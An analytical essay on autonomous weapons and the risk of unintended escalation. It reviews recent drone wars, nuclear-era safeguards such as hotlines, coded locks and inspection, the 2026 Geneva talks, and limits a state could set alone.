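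The July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is different because software apparently chose the target. The software ran on a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for ordinary commercial uses, according to reporting relayed by Help Net Security. But someone still decided to send a drone with no remote pilot into a city to find its own target. The attack did not enlarge the war in any way identified in the reporting. Russia had been hitting Ukrainian cities for more than four years, so another strike on civilians crossed no new line. The same mistake on the first night of a crisis between countries not yet at war could have had a very different effect.

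### Four days in May

India and Pakistan came closer to that situation in 2025, because they were at peace, both had nuclear weapons, and both used drones on a large scale against each other for the first time. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and bombed nine sites on 7 May. Over the next two nights each side accused the other of sending dozens or hundreds of drones. On 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases and Pakistan fired missiles at Indian ones. That afternoon senior officers from the two sides agreed by telephone to stop.

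The drones gave both governments an option between a protest and an air raid, as Lin-Greenberg's argument would suggest. But the fighting still grew, and the attacks on air bases came two days later. There is no public evidence that a machine caused any step in the escalation. Governments announced the main attacks and defended them afterwards. The one uncertainty concerns India's use of the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition related to the Harpy, against Pakistani air defences. An operator can steer the Harop by camera, but it can also home in on a radar by itself. Even if India used that mode, its officers had already decided to attack radars.

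A better test of accidental escalation between these two countries came three years earlier, in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Indian officials first blamed a technical malfunction, and the air force later dismissed three officers. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry, but did not fire back. However, this was a single missile in a quiet month. If it had arrived on the night of 9 May 2025, when Pakistan was expecting missiles, officials in Islamabad would have had little reason to think it was a mistake.

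### Ten thousand targets in Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, AI tools mostly helped people decide faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said the tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people still decided what to shoot. The United States and Israel chose to start the war, and Iran's leaders chose to retaliate against Israel and the Gulf states. No public account attributes any major step in the war to a system that acted without orders.

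American forces struck 10,000 targets in four weeks, about 357 a day, or one every four minutes. That pace raises the question of whether people examined the targets or approved whatever the software put in front of them, but the total is consistent with either. A 20-minute check of each target would require about 15 officers working eight-hour shifts, which any large headquarters could provide, and a two-minute check would require two. Formal authority doesn't settle the question either, since the Patriot crews of 2003 were also formally in charge.

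Faster targeting could also widen a war without any machine acting alone. A president who hears that the air force can hit hundreds of targets a day may expect a short campaign and be readier to start one, as governments in 1914 took more risks because they hoped for a quick victory. This is plausible for Iran, but nobody outside the deliberations knows how much the promised speed influenced the decision, and investigators could not determine that from wreckage.

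### What these wars could not test

These wars are evidence against the idea that large numbers of drones will quickly lead governments into wars they don't want. They are much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people steered or programmed most of the drones towards particular targets. No two major powers have yet fought each other with large autonomous forces. Iran had nothing comparable to the American systems, and Altmann and Sauer never expected a flash war between such unequal sides. India and Pakistan fought for four days, mostly at a distance. Russia and Ukraine are the closest match, but they were already fighting a full-scale war when their drones began to choose targets.

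The first clash started by a weapon acting on its own would also be hard to recognise. American inquiries into the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns had access to the crews and much of the recorded data, but still left important points in dispute. Russia has published nothing similar about Zaporizhzhia. A government whose weapon had done this would have good reason to claim that the attack was deliberate, and an enemy whose radar station had been hit would probably believe it.

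## Whether nuclear safeguards can be applied to autonomous weapons

If an Eastland munition destroyed Westland's radar station by mistake, Eastland would need a way to tell Westland it was a mistake, and Westland would need a reason to believe it. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and from the early 1960s they developed safeguards, some by agreement and some on their own. These safeguards did not require friendly relations, but most relied on facts about nuclear weapons that may not be true of drones. The last column of the table is a judgement.

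| Safeguard | What it relied on | What a version for autonomous weapons would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Time between an incident and the response | Some trust in what the other side says |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Captains who could see each other and had crews to protect | Little trust, because each side can watch how the other's vehicles behave |
| Treaty limiting missile defence, 1972 | Large radars that satellites could photograph | A lot of trust, especially under water |
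| Coded locks on warheads, from the 1960s | A government that wanted tight control of a few thousand weapons | Nobody else's agreement |
| Launch notifications, 1971 and 1988 | Few launches, planned well ahead | Some trust, and only for exercises and tests |
| Counting and inspection, from 1972 | Objects that take months to build or alter | Inspection, which a software update could defeat |

### Time to explain

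During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters because written messages were harder to misunderstand and gave leaders time to think. During the Six-Day War of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

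A hotline can't interrupt two swarms that are already fighting, but it can help with the slower decision that follows. Westland took until dawn to bomb Eastland's airfields, so a message at midnight could have arrived in time. But Eastland would first have to know what its munition had done, and a loitering munition usually destroys its records when it hits something. An aggressor would also claim that the attack was an accident, so Eastland would be more convincing if it grounded its other munitions at the same time, which Westland could see for itself.

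Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Rules for machines that meet

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker scraped against two Soviet warships on consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed in May 1972, required captains to keep clear of each other, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and it needed no inspectors because each captain could see what the other was doing.

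In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking vehicles that can act by themselves and keeping them out of agreed areas.

Restricting how a machine behaves is the most promising of the borrowed ideas, because other states can check compliance without examining its software. If Eastland's drone boats must stay at least 500 metres from Westland's ships, for example, Westland can measure the distance. Deliberate violations are also less likely when a program controls the boat than when an angry captain does.

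An enemy who knows that a boat will always turn away at 500 metres can use the rule to herd it, so navies will want exceptions, and every exception makes the boat harder to predict. The 1972 agreement worked partly because a collision could kill sailors on both sides, which isn't true when one of the vessels is a drone. In March 2023, according to American officials, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller. Russia denied hitting it. The pilot might have been more careful around an aircraft with people aboard, although Russian pilots have harassed crewed aircraft too.

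Launch notifications are harder to copy. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile test, including the date and the areas of launch and impact. This worked because there were few launches and neither side lost anything by announcing them. If Ukraine launched drones as fast as it says it makes them, it would have to send about 27,000 notices a day. States could still announce large swarm exercises near a border, which are most likely to look like preparations for an attack.

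Advance notice of a launch has to cover the right weapon and reach the right people. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crew. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but that agreement didn't cover the cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. Even a broader agreement could not have provided advance notice of an accidental launch.

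### Locks on warheads and limits on shields

Around 1960, members of Congress found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe guarded by little more than a sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons stationed there. Until someone enters the right code, the lock keeps the arming circuit open, so the weapon won't produce a nuclear explosion. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

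No treaty required these locks, and the United States gained from them even if the Soviet Union had none. But a lock is useful only if the people who hold the weapon want it to work. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

An army could require a similar code to switch a weapon to automatic attack, which would stop a nervous lieutenant or a thief from doing so. However, a commander expecting jamming would hand out the codes before the battle, which is pre-delegation again. The code also wouldn't prevent a properly unlocked weapon from attacking the wrong target, and most fears about autonomous weapons concern this kind of authorised use.

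The 1972 treaty on missile defence was a different kind of safeguard, since it protected each side's ability to retaliate. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, which a later protocol cut to one site. Neither side could build a national shield in secret because the radars were enormous and took years to finish. In 1983, American satellites spotted one in the wrong place, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and Moscow admitted six years later that the radar broke the treaty. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

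A modern equivalent of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty might keep submarine-hunting drones out of the seas where a rival's missile submarines patrol. If the closed area were large enough, it would reveal little about where the submarines were. But satellites can't see a small drone under water, so each government would have to trust the other or keep searching its own waters. The United States would also give up an advantage over Russia and China, whereas in 1972 neither superpower had a working missile defense.

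### Why inspectors can't count software

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads. The two governments exchanged lists of their weapons, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. On ten of those visits, inspectors could pick a missile and check how many warheads it carried. Russia stopped taking part in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

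A few visits can be enough because the inspected side doesn't know which missile the inspectors will choose. Suppose that a country has put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors pick ten at random over a year. The chance that they find at least one is

*1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%*

and after two years it is about 88%. The country can't easily avoid this by cheating only between visits, because adding warheads to a large missile force takes months.

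Suppose Eastland has promised that its 10,000 drones will attack only with an operator's approval. Inspectors check ten of them, read every line of the software and find nothing wrong. After they leave, Eastland does what Ford warned of and sends all 10,000 drones different software, perhaps overnight. The inspection had no chance of catching this, even if it had covered every drone.

Engineers could build weapons whose software nobody can change, but armies would strongly object because they couldn't fix errors. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed because its corrected software arrived a day late, and permanent software could not have been corrected at all. Governments also don't want to show anyone their code. In September 2026, Türkiye asked the expert group in Geneva to record that nothing in its report required states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations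 transcript.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested verifying each attack instead of the weapon. The control station would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would then compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anybody alters the record, and send only the hash to an international body. The hash reveals nothing about the battle. If another state later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the accused state could open only that attack's record, and the body could check it against the hash.

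The method would make it hard for a state to invent a human operator after an attack. It would not show that the operator had thought about the attack. A state could also have a computer press the button and record that as a human decision. A state that refused to open a record would look guilty but might not care. The scheme would therefore work much better for governments that want to prove they are complying, such as one accused over an accident, than for governments determined to cheat.

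Another approach is to limit weapons by features that are visible from the outside, as Scharre and Megan Lamberth have suggested for military AI generally. One example would be a ban on very small armed drones. It would have to cover remotely piloted drones too, because they look the same as autonomous ones. Few armies would agree to that after several years in which both sides in Ukraine have depended on cheap piloted drones.

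### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

The narrowest proposal would place no limits on drones and would only have governments keep people in control of nuclear launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

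In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes this from the White House and notes that the official Chinese summary made the same point. This was the first such statement by the two countries, but it is narrower than the American commitment of 2022. It covers the decision but not the information a leader bases it on. A president who ordered a nuclear strike because of an AI program's false warning of incoming missiles would still be complying with the statement.

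The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with resolution 80/23, which calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. According to Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, no nuclear-armed state supported it, and these states objected that its vague language could restrict military development. They may also have worried that "command systems" would cover early warning and communications, where they already use or want to use AI. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, so refusing to support this one had few consequences for them.

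Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". In the vaguer Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Neither account cites a written agreement on AI.

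Bessent described two different rules. The first would require people to be involved in every military decision, so a Phalanx could not fire in automatic mode, which the US Navy would surely not accept. The second would cover only "major" operations, and its effect would depend heavily on what counts as major, because a flash war would begin with actions that nobody considered major.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi the same day in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but not negotiations to reduce their arsenals, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply, according to Head Topics' *Trump Xi Putin Issue Peace Declaration at APEC 2026 Summit* (2026). A less noticed agreement between Trump and Xi to improve communication on AI risks may prove more useful. They reached it at meetings earlier that year, The Straits Times' *Trump,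 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

Nobody can verify a promise to keep nuclear launch under human control. This matters less when a government wants to frighten its enemies with automatic launch, as Putin does in the British survey experiments, because it would have to announce the system and so break the promise in public. A government that automated its retaliation because it feared a first strike could do so secretly and still claim to keep the promise. Much would also depend on how the promise defined human control. Perimeter, on the usual account, leaves the last step to an officer in a bunker, so Russia could describe it as being under human control.

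Some of the technical safeguards under discussion do not depend on promises. Pravda.Ru lists physically separating launch systems from networks that run AI, with data passing to command posts through one-way links and human operators. This should keep a program from sending a launch order. It would help less against false warnings, because they travel to command posts in the same direction as real ones, as they did in June 1980.

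### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

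Other published totals differ because they measure different things. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. But in September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), only 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, had said they supported moving to negotiations.

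The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) compares the main proposals with the result:

| | What experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal circulated at the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
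| Adopted | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over when observers could speak, so the states met informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the draft's wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft told experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a summary of Politico's report in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

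Under the adopted mandate, the experts will set out how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and what would help states follow them. They will also consider whether those laws need developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. They first meet on 1 March 2027 and report in 2028. They too work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol. Any protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

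According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks its supporters should now pursue one elsewhere. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes beyond the previous one, which asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). But the states that could block a treaty in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, so Løvold's pessimism seems more justified unless one of them changes its mind.

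### The case for existing law and the case for a treaty

States that prefer existing law point out that the laws of war already cover every weapon. A commander may not attack civilians with either a drone or a rifle, and nobody can transfer responsibility to the machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep control of its own weapons.

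In a paper of 4 November, described by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that American officials also feared a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. Japan held in 2024 that rules need the states with advanced technology to take part. A treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its most heavily armed neighbours.

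Supporters of a treaty answer that general principles leave too much open. Austria argued in September that states would otherwise develop a "myriad" of national interpretations, and that another round of discussion would not resolve the issue after years of talks had failed to. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. It complains that the experts' text mostly repeats principles that already bind everyone. In The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, warned that states could wait until it was too late.

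The supporters have the stronger argument on protecting civilians. A rule against unpredictable weapons would give engineers guidance that "distinguish civilians from combatants" does not. The American point about speed is fair, but a state can follow guidelines while negotiating a treaty. The objection about participation is stronger. Several European countries have recently left the treaty banning landmines because they feel threatened by Russia, which has never joined it.

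Hardly any of this concerns escalation, though. The laws of war regulate how armies fight, and a radar station is normally a lawful target. Eastland's munition could comply with every principle in the Geneva text, kill no civilians and still convince Westland that a nuclear attack was coming. A treaty to prevent unintended wars would need different rules from one to prevent massacres by drone, and negotiators in Geneva are discussing only the latter.

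### Limits a state could set alone

Some measures in the experts' text would help with both problems. The text asks states to limit a weapon's targets, how long it operates and over what area, and to make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), spelled out a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.

Limiting how long a weapon can act without human control is an old idea. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to be designed so that at least 90% destroy themselves within 30 days. The Pentagon's 2023 rules, which didn't need any other country's agreement, require an autonomous weapon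 to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator.

The limits prevent different accidents. In the earlier example, a navigation fault carried Eastland's munition across the river to a radar station ten kilometres beyond it. A limit on area would not have helped, because the munition relies on its navigation to stay inside the area. A time limit might have helped. If the unit launched the munition 20 kilometres behind the river, and it flew at 100 kilometres an hour and shut itself down after 15 minutes, it could travel at most 25 kilometres, five short of the radar station. But Eastland would then need 24 launches to watch the river for six hours, instead of one launch of a six-hour munition.

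Limiting the number of drones in each automatic reply would curb escalation. In the earlier model, where each side answered with 1.5 times what it received, the tenth reply involved about 577 drones. If Eastland alone limits its automatic replies to 20 drones, Westland's replies stop growing at 30, and the tenth reply involves 20. At one exchange a second, Eastland's 5,000 drones would last more than eight minutes instead of less than fifteen seconds. That would still be too short for a cabinet to act, but an officer at a console would have time to notice and call somebody.

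The disadvantage for Eastland is that it sends only 20 drones for every 30 it receives. A complete pause would put it at a greater disadvantage because Westland, unlike a trader in a halted market, could keep attacking. A government is therefore more likely to accept such limits on weapons that attack targets across a border than on the guns that defend its ships, since a pause of a few seconds could lose a ship. The limits would also do more good on the cross-border weapons, because shooting down a missile gives the other side less to retaliate for than an attack on its territory does.

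Limits of this kind are worth having even without trust or inspection, because they protect the country that sets them from its own mistakes. They would reassure a rival much less. Eastland can remove its limit on replies with a software update on the first night of a crisis, and Westland's planners will assume that it has.
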